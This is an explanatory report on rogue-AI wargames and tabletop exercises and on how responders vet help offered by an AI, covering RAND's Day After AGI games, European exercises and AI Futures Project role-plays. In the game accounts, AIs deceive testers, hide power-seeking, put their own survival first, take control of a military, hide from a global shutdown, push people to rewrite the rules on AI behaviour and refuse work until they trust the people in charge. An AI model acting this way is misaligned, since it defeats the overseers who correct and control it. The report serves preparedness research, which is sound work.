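# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises of Rogue-AI Crises: How Responders Treat Help Offered by an AI

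## What are rogue-AI exercises, and what counts as vetting an AI's help?

A rogue-AI exercise is a rehearsal of a crisis in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developers and operators. Governments, think tanks and AI laboratories run these exercises. Participants face a fictional emergency, such as software agents spreading through a country's power and water systems, and work out how they would respond.

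During such a crisis, an AI may well offer responders help, such as a diagnosis, a piece of code or a list of machines to switch off. The offer may even come from the system they are trying to contain. Vetting is any check that responders make before they use such help. Every check takes time, so responders may skip it when time is short. What an exercise can reveal about this behaviour depends a good deal on how the organisers designed it.

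### Tabletop exercises, wargames and role-play

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario that helps a group find the strengths and weaknesses of its plans, according to the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the standard guidance from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. In the basic version, the scenario stays the same while the players work through a list of problems, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from FEMA's training courses. A group in such a session could accept deliberately harmful advice and never find out, because the scenario doesn't change in response to the group's decisions.

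The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives a working definition of a wargame as a model of warfare in which players' decisions shape events and events in turn shape their decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires that people make the decisions, face resistance, and then respond to the consequences. That resistance can come from an opposing team, scarce resources, or incomplete information.

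Either format can include role-play, in which a participant speaks and decides as somebody else, such as a minister or a company's head of security. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a looser form, in which players at the research organisation RAND represented the interests of a government post but were free to depart from them.

People use the terms "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about states and companies racing to build advanced AI, began as free-form role-play and took on a fixed structure in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls it a tabletop exercise. But it is a wargame by NATO Allied Command Transformation's definition, because each team commits to its moves without knowing the other teams' moves, and the facilitator then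 works out the combined result. The label on a report is therefore a poor guide to which kind of exercise was run, and it is better to ask whether the players' choices affected what happened to them.

The facilitator presents the scenario, puts questions to the group and keeps the discussion moving. This role carries a lot of influence over whether players run a check, since asking "does anyone want to verify this?" prompts them to verify. In its *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) tells evaluators, who watch and take notes, not to prompt players, but facilitators can hardly follow that rule because their job is to prompt.

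An inject is new information that the organisers give players during the exercise, such as a news report, a call from a minister, or a message in which an AI offers help. FEMA describes injects as scripted events that prompt players to act. Experienced players know this, so they may read the AI's offer as a hint about where the story goes next or, in an exercise about rogue AI, as an obvious trap. This makes trust hard to study, because both reactions are guesses about the organisers rather than judgements about an AI.

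Adjudication means deciding what a player's move leads to. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four methods:

- free adjudication, in which umpires use their professional judgement;
- rigid adjudication, which follows fixed rules and data;
- semi-rigid adjudication, in which an umpire may overrule the result that the rules give;
- consensual adjudication, in which players and umpires agree on the outcome together.

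The method of adjudication matters when players act on an AI's help. Suppose they run a repair program that an AI wrote. With rigid adjudication, the organisers can decide before play whether the program works. With free adjudication, an umpire may decide after watching the players, and may reward or punish their trust according to the umpire's own opinion of AI. With consensual adjudication, the players help decide whether their own trust was wise.

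The after-action report comes last and is the organisers' written account of what players did and said. HSToday, a trade outlet for US homeland security, lists the usual contents of these reports as strengths, areas for improvement, the performance of capabilities, and corrective actions. Such a report could easily include a line like "the group agreed to isolate the affected servers" without recording where the group got its list of servers.

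### Where the help comes from

The offer may come from the suspect system (the AI that responders are trying to contain), from another AI that they believe to be sound, or from an AI whose loyalty nobody knows. Loyalty here means whose aims the AI's output serves. The argument for checking these sources differently is based on reasoning about the situation, not on experiments.

The suspect system's help could be the most valuable on offer, because it may hold the only accurate record of where it has copied itself. But it is also the source most likely to mislead on purpose. Even a fluent explanation from the system should count for little, since it comes from the same source as the original claim. Responders need independent evidence, such as logs the system could not have altered or a copy of a machine that an analyst inspects offline. They also have to check for what the system left out.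 If it lists forty machines and all forty turn out to be infected, the list may still be deceptive, because it may omit a more important one.

Responders might believe an AI is sound if, for example, it comes from a different developer and runs on a network that the suspect system has never reached. The main worry is then ordinary error, and responders can check the AI's answers as they would a competent colleague's, by examining the evidence and asking whether a specialist agrees. The AI's explanation is also useful in this case. But responders should be able to say why the suspect system could not have tampered with this AI. They should also check what the AI has been reading, because even a sound model can give a false answer if the suspect system has falsified the logs.

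A vendor's assistant that was already running on the affected network when the incident began is a good example of an AI of unknown loyalty. Before responders evaluate its answer, they need to establish who operates the assistant, what had access to it, and whether anyone has verified its software since the incident began. A second copy of the same model does not count as a second opinion, because whatever compromised one copy may have compromised both. If time runs out before they can settle any of this, it seems prudent to treat the offer as though the suspect system had made it, even though they will discard some good help as a result.

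### What an observer can record

An observer cannot see trust, but can see a player check an AI's help by asking for its sources, running its code on a machine with no network connection, or calling an outside expert for a second opinion. Refusing the help and accepting it unchecked are not checks, but the observer needs to record them too, because otherwise the notes would cover only the careful players.

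Delay is harder to classify because players who pause may or may not be checking the AI's help. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that some players refuse to make any decision in a wargame because they fear being judged for making the wrong one. Observers therefore have to record what players did during the delay.

Responders can err by using harmful help or by rejecting sound help, and precautions against one error tend to make the other more likely. A group that refuses every offer will never use harmful help, but it will also reject all the sound help, so the number of refusals is a bad measure of how well a group vets.

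In an invented example, rogue agents have spread through a regional electricity company, and the players are its emergency team. At 14:30 the facilitator announces that the agents will reach the grid controls at 15:00. An AI then offers a list of 40 of the company's 400 servers that it says are infected, and recommends disconnecting them at once. Only the organisers know whether the list is accurate.

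| Response | Entry in the observer's notes |
|---|---|
| Asks for sources | 14:32. Network lead asks how the AI picked the 40. It cites logs of outgoing traffic. She opens the logs for three of the servers herself, and all three fit. |
| Tests in isolation | 14:33. Analyst copies two listed servers and one unlisted server to an offline machine. 14:45. Finds rogue code on both listed servers, none on the other. |
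| Seeks a second opinion | 14:34. Deputy rings the security contractor and asks for its own list before reading out the AI's. Contractor has 37 of the 40, plus two more. |
| Delays | 14:35. Chair sets the list aside "until we know more". Nobody takes on the job of finding out. List comes up again at 14:52. |
| Refuses | 14:31. Chair rules out any help from an AI. Team starts to search all 400 servers by hand. Nobody opens the list. |
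| Accepts unchecked | 14:31. Operations lead orders the team to disconnect all 40. Nobody asks about the list. |

The first entry counts as vetting because the network lead opened the logs herself. A player who asks for sources, hears a confident reply and goes ahead has checked almost nothing. The deputy asked for the contractor's list before revealing the AI's, so the contractor could not simply agree with the AI's. Real teams would also mix these responses, perhaps by disconnecting five servers they can do without while an analyst examines the rest.

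Suppose the list is harmful because it names healthy servers that monitor the grid and omits the infected ones. The operations lead who accepted it has then left the company unable to monitor the grid. If the list is sound, the same order saves the grid, and the chair who refused has given up the best chance of stopping the agents. A lucky team and a careful team can get the same result, so the notes have to record what the team did as well as the outcome. Whether the analyst was right to take twelve minutes depends on how much harm the delay does and how likely the list is to be wrong.

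The format of the exercise changes what these entries mean. In a basic tabletop, the analyst would only say that she would copy three servers, which uses none of the thirty minutes, and the facilitator would have to make up what she found. A wargame with a running clock could deduct the time the check takes, and her choice would then be better evidence of what she does when checking uses up time she needs.

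Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it.

At the electricity company, automation bias might lead the team to disconnect 40 servers without asking a question, or to never look at the 360 servers missing from the list. But a single entry under "accepts unchecked" would not establish automation bias, because the operations lead may have reasoned that the team could reconnect a healthy server in seconds, or may have assumed the list was a hint from the organisers. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would usually have to ask the player for their reasons afterwards.

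### What the organisers were looking for

Organisers design most exercises to find gaps in plans, not to measure whether players vet an AI's help. The CISA guidance they work from tells evaluators to focus on plans, policies and procedures, and its closing debrief asks players which major gaps need attention. Exercises about AI have also had other purposes, but none was to measure vetting. At RAND, Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which issues players struggled with, which capabilities they lacked and which playbooks they needed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say *Intelligence Rising* aims to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

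An exercise's purpose determines what observers write down. Exercise guidance from NACCHO, an association of local health officials in the US, includes evaluation guides that focus observers on tasks relevant to the exercise's objectives. The guides in a ready-made American kit, *AP HSEEP TTX in a Box EDT Instructions*, list "Expected Player Actions". If the planners never expected anyone to question an AI, that action won't be on the list, and a busy observer may well not record it. Records can also be incomplete because facilitators don't fill in the forms. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* had a form to complete after each game, which included a ranking of eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states, but they completed it for only 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed.

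Organisers could make vetting an objective of an exercise. In FEMA's example of a well-made objective, a city's staff must issue a public alert about a hazardous material spill within 15 minutes, which an observer can confirm. An objective about checking an AI's list of servers could also specify an act and a time limit. Without such an objective, an after-action report that doesn't mention vetting is weak evidence of carelessness, because the players may have checked without anyone recording it, or no AI may have offered them anything to check.

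## What have officials done in exercises about a rogue AI?

The evidence about vetting in rogue-AI exercises comes indirectly, from what players asked for, whose claims they relied on, and what they wanted to do before they knew what had happened. RAND has published the fullest account of such evidence, for a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The players played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In each turn, an expert briefed the players and took their questions, and then the players discussed what the president should do. They were also given a set of options that, in the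 scenario, came from their staffs.

The first turn opens after a massive cyberattack on the United States has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Other countries report similar attacks, and the US government doesn't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through machines around the world and begun to take over factories.

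Most of the people playing cabinet members had never worked in government at that level, or at all. The participant table adds up to 50 players, including 17 current or former officials, 11 of whom played in the same run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

| Run | Current or former officials | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

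Smith and colleagues don't give separate results for each run, but they often say how many of the four runs a point came up in. A point that came up in all four must have come up among the officials in the fourth, while one that came up in only one or two may have come entirely from analysts. Even "all four" only means that somebody in each room raised the point, not that most people there agreed. The organisers also adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between runs, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

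### Who did it, and what to switch off

In every run, players spent part of the first turn trying to work out who had launched the attack. They cared because the right response depended on the culprit, and the government could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

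Whoever supplies the attribution therefore strongly influences what the government does next. An AI that confidently named China could push the committee towards a military confrontation, and a rogue system would have an obvious motive to blame someone else. In the game, however, the organisers told players who was responsible at the start of the second turn. They presented this as a confirmed fact, and it was true within the story. The players had no reason to check it, so their acceptance of it doesn't show how they would treat an attribution from an AI.

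Players also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps partly substitute for vetting, because they don't depend on identifying the culprit correctly. Some checking is still needed, because someone has to judge which data centres might be compromised, and that judgment could be wrong.

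Fear of another attack made players want to act faster. They said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones, though they also wanted information about what was coming. This suggests they might vet an AI's offer of help less carefully if it gave them a quick way to act. The exercise didn't test this, since no player had to choose between checking an offer and meeting a deadline.

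The clearest gap was in knowing what to switch off. Players in every run wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and disconnect critical infrastructure before the attackers reached it, but they doubted that the government could do this. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect. Without one, they started from the critical infrastructure sectors defined by the US Department of Homeland Security.

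A list of sectors covers whole areas of the economy, such as energy, so it is too broad to identify which machine to disconnect. An AI could offer the list these players lacked, like the list of 40 servers in the electricity company example. The players would find it hard to turn down, and hard to check because they would have no list of their own to compare it with. Nobody offered them such a list, so this is an inference from what they lacked.

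A mistake at this level could do far more damage than disconnecting a few healthy servers. In the second turn, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics across an area. They had a poor idea of the target, and admitted that they didn't know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society.

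### What players wanted from AI companies and from AI

Players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, so it could judge the threat, trace the model's origin and develop countermeasures. They also saw value in capturing copies of the rogue model to study. These copies would give analysts the independent evidence they need for vetting.

Many players pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work at private companies. The government might therefore need a standing arrangement with the AI laboratories, whose tools might also be better than its own. It would also depend on the owners of the affected networks, because it can't monitor those networks itself.

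This dependence complicates vetting, because the laboratory best able to examine the rogue agents may be the one that built them, and it would have reasons to play down its responsibility. Players wanted a way to establish who owned or had created the agents, but Smith and colleagues don't report any discussion of what to do if it turned out to be the company advising the government.

Some players in every run said that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a plan for developing and deploying such defences quickly. Smith and colleagues record no discussion of how to check a defensive AI before relying on it.

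The omission probably means that players didn't spend much of the discussion on the question "how would we know this AI is on our side?" The notetakers were listening for the issues players struggled with and the capabilities they wanted, and the question fits both categories. A single remark could still have gone unrecorded. The players were also discussing a future programme rather than software that someone had just offered them, and people may well leave testing for later when they discuss a programme. The underlying problem is real. Investigators of a July 2026 attack by AI agents relied heavily on one of the models that had taken part, as Mother Jones reported in *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

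The players did suspect that technology might be compromised when they discussed two other subjects. In one run, they pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network, so the government couldn't rely on its usual channels. When players discussed shutdown switches, some suggested building them physically into the machines, in case the machines were already compromised. Vetting advice also requires asking what the suspect system might control, but there is no record of anyone doing this.

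Players in all four runs recommended responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but apparently only one group asked whether the rogue AI could listen in or alter the messages.

The AI never communicated with the players, so they had to guess at its goals. They said they needed to understand its motives and psychology better in order to communicate with it, and some were evidently willing to try. Because the organisers didn't write any replies from the AI, the players never received an offer of help from the suspect system, and the exercise can't show whether officials would have accepted, checked or refused one.

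### The rest of RAND's series

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. In an early account of the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and said the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

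The most relevant games in the series are the 26 about loss of control that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026 and compiled in a 2026 report. Two of the five scenarios concern energy, one called European Energy and one set on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society.

According to RAND's summary, the players had to prepare for a period in which public trust, the economy and technical control might all break down. The summary mentions no AI that offers help, in Remote Control or in the other four. A two-paragraph summary could easily omit such a detail, so this is very weak evidence that no AI offered help.

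Adding together RAND's totals for the series could count some games twice, because RAND groups its games in overlapping ways. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held or set in Europe, played over some of the same months, and may include the European Energy games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26, and shares the Business and Civil Society scenario with the set on loss of control.

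Based on the economic games, RAND urges governments to build the capacity to evaluate advanced AI systems independently, so that they don't have to rely on what the laboratories report about themselves.

For the same report, RAND's researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes from the games, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. This was a small, real case of vetting, but they had time to do it and no reason to suspect the tool, so it is little evidence of what responders would do in a crisis. The record also has a weakness, because a synthesis of 26 games could easily leave out one player's question about where a piece of advice came from, whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

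### When players think time is short

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario has no rogue AI, but it shows how players' sense of urgency affected their recommendations. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

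The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they understood AGI to be. Players given the same briefing therefore disagreed about how urgent the situation was. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever developed it first favoured a more aggressive response.

Predd and colleagues say that carrying out such a response would mean short-circuiting the government's traditional processes. That description of the response doesn't establish that players asked to skip any particular check. Normal government processes also involve much more than checking facts, such as consulting other departments and finding the legal authority to act. Still, bypassing reviews to save time could remove a chance for someone to ask whether a claim is true.

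The players recognised that they had to judge whether China's timetable was technically plausible and whether the company had built what it said it had. Girven lists both credible technical verification and the ability to act quickly among the needs that came up across the six runs. These needs conflict unless the government prepares the means of verification beforehand. None of the published findings show which one players would have chosen if they could have had only one.

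Two other RAND scenarios concern people who exploit AI or the public's feelings about it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about AI-generated viruses. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players in these seven games again struggled to determine who was responsible in time for the answer to be useful. Slow attribution is evidently a problem well beyond rogue AI, and a tool that promised to speed it up would appeal to officials in many kinds of crisis.

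### European officials and a developer's word

The strongest evidence about officials in particular comes from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of the cabinet (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

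The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run the new model, so the government lost the influence it had had over the first developer. The scenario is about misuse rather than rogue AI, because FlowGPT was following the criminals' instructions.

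The officials needed to know how dangerous FlowGPT was but had no trustworthy way to find out for themselves. They relied on risk assessments volunteered by the developer, which chose what information to share and might be biased. The government had its own reasons to prefer a reassuring answer, because acting against a company it had championed would mean admitting a failure and suffering political and economic damage.

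The developer's position resembled that of a suspect AI offering help, since the developer knew more than anyone else, had an interest in the answer, and could leave things out unnoticed. The officials saw the problem. The priorities that emerged from their discussions included independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks and a more structured flow of information from developers to governments, with public funding and procurement as leverage to get it.

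The comparison has limits. Officials have long experience of companies that describe their own products favourably, and they understand the motive, but they have much less experience of software that might deliberately mislead them. The officials may also have relied on the developer largely because of how the scenario was set up. If the organisers provided no independent evaluator, the officials couldn't have consulted one, and their reliance reflects the lack of an alternative more than how careful they were. Shamir and colleagues also don't say in their published summary what the officials did with the developer's assessment.

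The second turn supports a further inference. Because anyone could download the competing model, a government could have tested it without the developer's permission, but only if it already had people who could run the tests when the crisis began.

Officials in these exercises also lost time because they had no agreed point at which an AI incident would count as a national emergency. They argued over what kind of event it was instead of dealing with it. That kind of debate can go on without anyone testing the claims involved, though an outside observer might mistake it for careful checking.

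### Exercises run by other organisations

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation the institute held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the Department of State, and foreign actors including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Later, they also had to deal with signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

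The institute says teams wrestled under time pressure with questions that included how to verify intelligence. Of the published exercises, this simulation is the closest to the situation responders would face, because players had to act on uncertain reports about an AI that might have escaped. But the institute gives no detailed results, such as what checks the teams tried, how long they took, or whether any team acted on a false report. One attendee said there was "no plan, no manual" for responding to such events, which describes the state of preparation rather than how the players behaved.

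Other governments have taken part in similar exercises. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, based its report *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it hosted with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The exercise was meant to explore how AI might develop and what that would mean for security, and CIGI calls the findings preliminary. In the United States, CISA led an exercise on AI security incidents in 2024.

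### Why no one has offered these players help

None of the organisers describe an exercise in which the suspect system offers help to the people trying to contain it. One may exist, since governments and companies don't publish every exercise they run, and several of the published accounts are short.

One likely reason is that these games take place at a senior level. In Robot Insurgency and the European exercises, the players are cabinet members or their equivalents, who rarely handle raw technical advice. An engineer or analyst would see the AI's list of infected machines first, and by the time it reached the cabinet it might be a line in a briefing paper that doesn't mention its source. The RAND players received their options from fictional staffs, whose work the organisers had written in advance, so those staffs would have done any vetting before the game began.

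Even if Robot Insurgency had included help offered by an AI, a cabinet-level game would mostly have tested whether senior officials ask where their staff's information comes from. A minister who asks can prompt a check that a tired analyst skipped, but the game wouldn't have shown whether anyone would test a piece of code.

Including an offer of help from an AI would also make an exercise harder to run. The organisers would have to write convincing answers to the players' questions about the help, as well as adjudicate the result. A two-hour discussion with no preparation leaves little time for that.

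### The laboratories' own exercises

Staff at AI laboratories would be among the people most likely to receive an AI's offer of help directly, because they run the systems and already work with AI tools. The laboratories hold exercises. According to Tom's Hardware (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*), Axios reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts financial services, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. The companies' leaders are reportedly preparing in private.

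OpenAI confirmed to Axios that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". This sounds like a tabletop exercise, although the company gave no details of the format. According to Tom's Hardware, the scenarios cover how to educate Congress after a major incident, which the planners expect might lead Congress to try to slow or stop AI development.

Outside researchers had recommended more operational exercises. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advised AI developers to set clear procedures for escalating an incident and to hold regular training exercises to make sure they work. They also noted that detecting a loss of control currently depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation. A company following the advice could test whether its staff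 know whom to call and whether they would run a repair script written by the model they were investigating.

No laboratory appears to have published what its staff did in any of these exercises, so outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios include an AI that offers help, or whether any company has tried to find out how its engineers would respond to one.

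## What happens when a player speaks for the AI?

The rogue AI in RAND's Robot Insurgency never spoke to the players. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise in which one player speaks for the AI. The other players can ask the AI for help and must decide what to do with its answer without knowing what it wants. The exercise therefore comes much closer than RAND's to testing how players vet an AI's help, although most of what is publicly known about it comes from players' accounts of their own games.

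### How the exercise works

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own development and surpass humans by the end of 2027. The exercise lets a group explore other ways such a future might unfold. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another played the chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI.

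Before play begins, the AI player rolls dice to determine the AI's values. An AI is aligned if it has the goals people want it to have, and misaligned otherwise. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

A facilitator then leads the group through 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months. The AI becomes more capable as the game goes on, including at training stronger AIs. Players pursue the goals of the people or organisations they represent. In at least one game, the AI player kept the dice result secret until the end, though the others could question the AI for clues. That group also rolled dice for other uncertain events, such as the outcome of a war. Players estimated how likely each result was, and the average set the odds.

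Because chance decides the AI's values, players can't assume that its offers are a trap. But an AI like Adler's would be hard to detect. Its advice could be sound on every question that didn't affect its survival, and a player who tested it on those questions would come to trust it without learning how it would behave on questions that did.

### Two games in Berkeley

Two groups played Kokotajlo's exercise in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, played OpenAI in one group and described the game in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024). The AIs could do more and more of the players' work, and everyone ended up delegating to them. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, without needing to manipulate anyone, because each player expected that holding back would mean losing to a rival who delegated.

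There was some checking. Mowshowitz says he gave OpenAI's alignment team more or less what it insisted on and took its worries seriously. At one point his side tried to bring its concerns to the woman playing the president, but she was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond.

Mowshowitz attributes the game's good outcome to the dice, which had given the AIs almost ideal values. He thinks misaligned AIs would have won, because the players' eventual pause in development was too loose to stop them. The good outcome is therefore not evidence that the players were right to delegate.

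The players knew that the AIs might betray them and used them anyway because refusing seemed worse, so their choice doesn't look like automation bias. Better tests would have helped only if a bad result could have persuaded the players to stop, which is doubtful while they believed their rivals would carry on.

Nathan Labenz gave a fuller account of checking in the other game in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2024), an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He played the safety teams at the AI companies, along with the press and the public. His teams ran simulated safety tests, and the AI player told him the results. The AIs passed with no major red flags, but the transcripts showed some behaviour the testers hadn't expected and couldn't explain, and the AIs sometimes solved problems in ways nobody understood.

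Labenz decided that further tests wouldn't settle the matter, because the AIs were improving too fast to study properly and a deceptive AI might pass any test his teams could devise. He asked the OpenAI player to limit the speed of development and threatened to go to Congress otherwise. The OpenAI player refused because China might get ahead. Labenz then split his teams. Some members left to warn the public, while others stayed because the test results had at least partly reassured them. Congress formed a committee that did little.

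Later in the game, the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, and the players thought either side could win. The AI offered to win the war for the United States if the president gave it control of the military. The president felt there was no choice and agreed. The AI won decisively, and China accepted peace. The AI player revealed afterward that the AI had been mostly benign all along.

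This closely resembles the decision responders would face in a real crisis, when an AI of unknown loyalty makes an offer under pressure. The earlier tests had left the AI's loyalty in doubt. Labenz mentions no new check when it made its offer, and the president accepted anyway. If the dice had fallen differently, the same decision would have given the armed forces to an enemy.

The person who spoke for the AI also reported what the safety tests had found. He may have reported the results fairly, but the safety teams had no evidence from anyone else. A real laboratory could avoid this weakness because its testers can run a model themselves and read the logs.

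### Missed warnings and false alarms

A player in a later game described it under the Chatham House Rule, without identifying the other participants or the player's own role. The organisers had made China's government unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. The AI wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. American companies tested it mainly for flagrant misconduct, which it would never have committed, so the tests did not reveal that it wanted power, and the AIs won easily.

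In this case the AI helped by giving advice. The player concluded that once AIs are capable enough, everyone with strategic influence must have an AI adviser, and that the AIs will use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. An official without an adviser would be at a disadvantage against those with one, the same competitive pressure that Mowshowitz described. The advisers could also remove a safeguard by persuading people to rewrite the document that sets out how an AI should behave. But the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

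Players can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an aligned AI. Another participant recalled hearing about a game in which the Western countries' AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it said it was deliberately holding back. They were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI.

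In a different game, an American AI refused to help develop stronger AIs until the companies put people it trusted in charge, but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. The other players can infer little about the AI's loyalty from a refusal like this, because an aligned AI might distrust the people in charge and a misaligned one might want to choose its own supervisors.

These stories suggest that players judge an AI partly by how cooperative it seems. That would be a poor way to vet one, since a misaligned AI has good reason to cooperate until it can safely stop. But the evidence that players do this is weak. It consists of a few short recollections, at least one of them second-hand.

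### Switching off every AI

One group tried to do without AI altogether. A player in this Washington game later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the group included prominent AI thinkers and people with government experience. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to shut AI down around the world by unplugging the servers. This took a few months in the game, and by the time they finished, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

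The players had switched off every AI that could have offered help, so they never had to vet an offer. The writer thought this had hurt their chances, since those AIs might have been able to compete with the rogue one. He asked whether defeating a rogue superintelligence would mean racing to hand power to other AIs, and whether people would then need to keep building stronger ones in case another rogue was hiding somewhere. He clearly favoured restraint, but conceded that humans might lose if they used only AIs that followed simple instructions while their opponent acted at superhuman speed.

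The answer depends on how fast a rogue AI could gain strength from a few computers, and on whether people could find it with tools they could test. A program that searches networks for copies of the rogue AI is much easier to check than an AI that runs the whole response. If such tools were good enough, responders wouldn't have to choose between refusing all help and handing over control.

We can't tell from the game whether they would be. At the end, the players discussed the situation instead of playing out their defeat, and largely agreed that the hidden AI would find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone else. This method, called consensual adjudication, shows what an informed group believed about superintelligence. The result doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, since the same AI might have won sooner if the players had left the servers running.

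### Intelligence Rising has no AI player

Players of *Intelligence Rising* spend much longer together than RAND's did, but none of them speaks for the AI. A game usually lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version with eight roles. The American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet and Tencent each had a chief executive and a head of AI research.

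These players build AI. They assign researchers to a project, roll dice to see whether it succeeds, and unlock new technologies and products. Each product's card lists its effect on the numbers in the game. A player can therefore own a powerful AI for several turns without hearing from it.

These rules don't require players to judge an AI's advice. Players could still have done so, because they may propose almost any action and a facilitator could have improvised an AI's reply. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns from the 43 games, including espionage, arguments over autonomous weapons and the hoarding of computing power, and none is about how players treated advice from an AI.

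Players sometimes had to decide what to believe about an AI. In a free-form game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the story, newspaper sources had confirmed that AGI existed, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The players had to weigh what people said about the system, which was more like assessing a developer's claims than checking a list of infected servers.

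The most relevant pattern is that companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. If real companies did the same, a government that relied on a developer's assurances would be making a mistake even before the AI offered help.

This finding rests on the recollections of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and regularly exchanged lessons from it, and no count supports the word "often". The facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe, so neglecting safety could have had different consequences from game to game. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. They may have neglected safety because they would really do so in that position, or because they were acting out what they already believed about AI companies.

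### The AI-box role-plays

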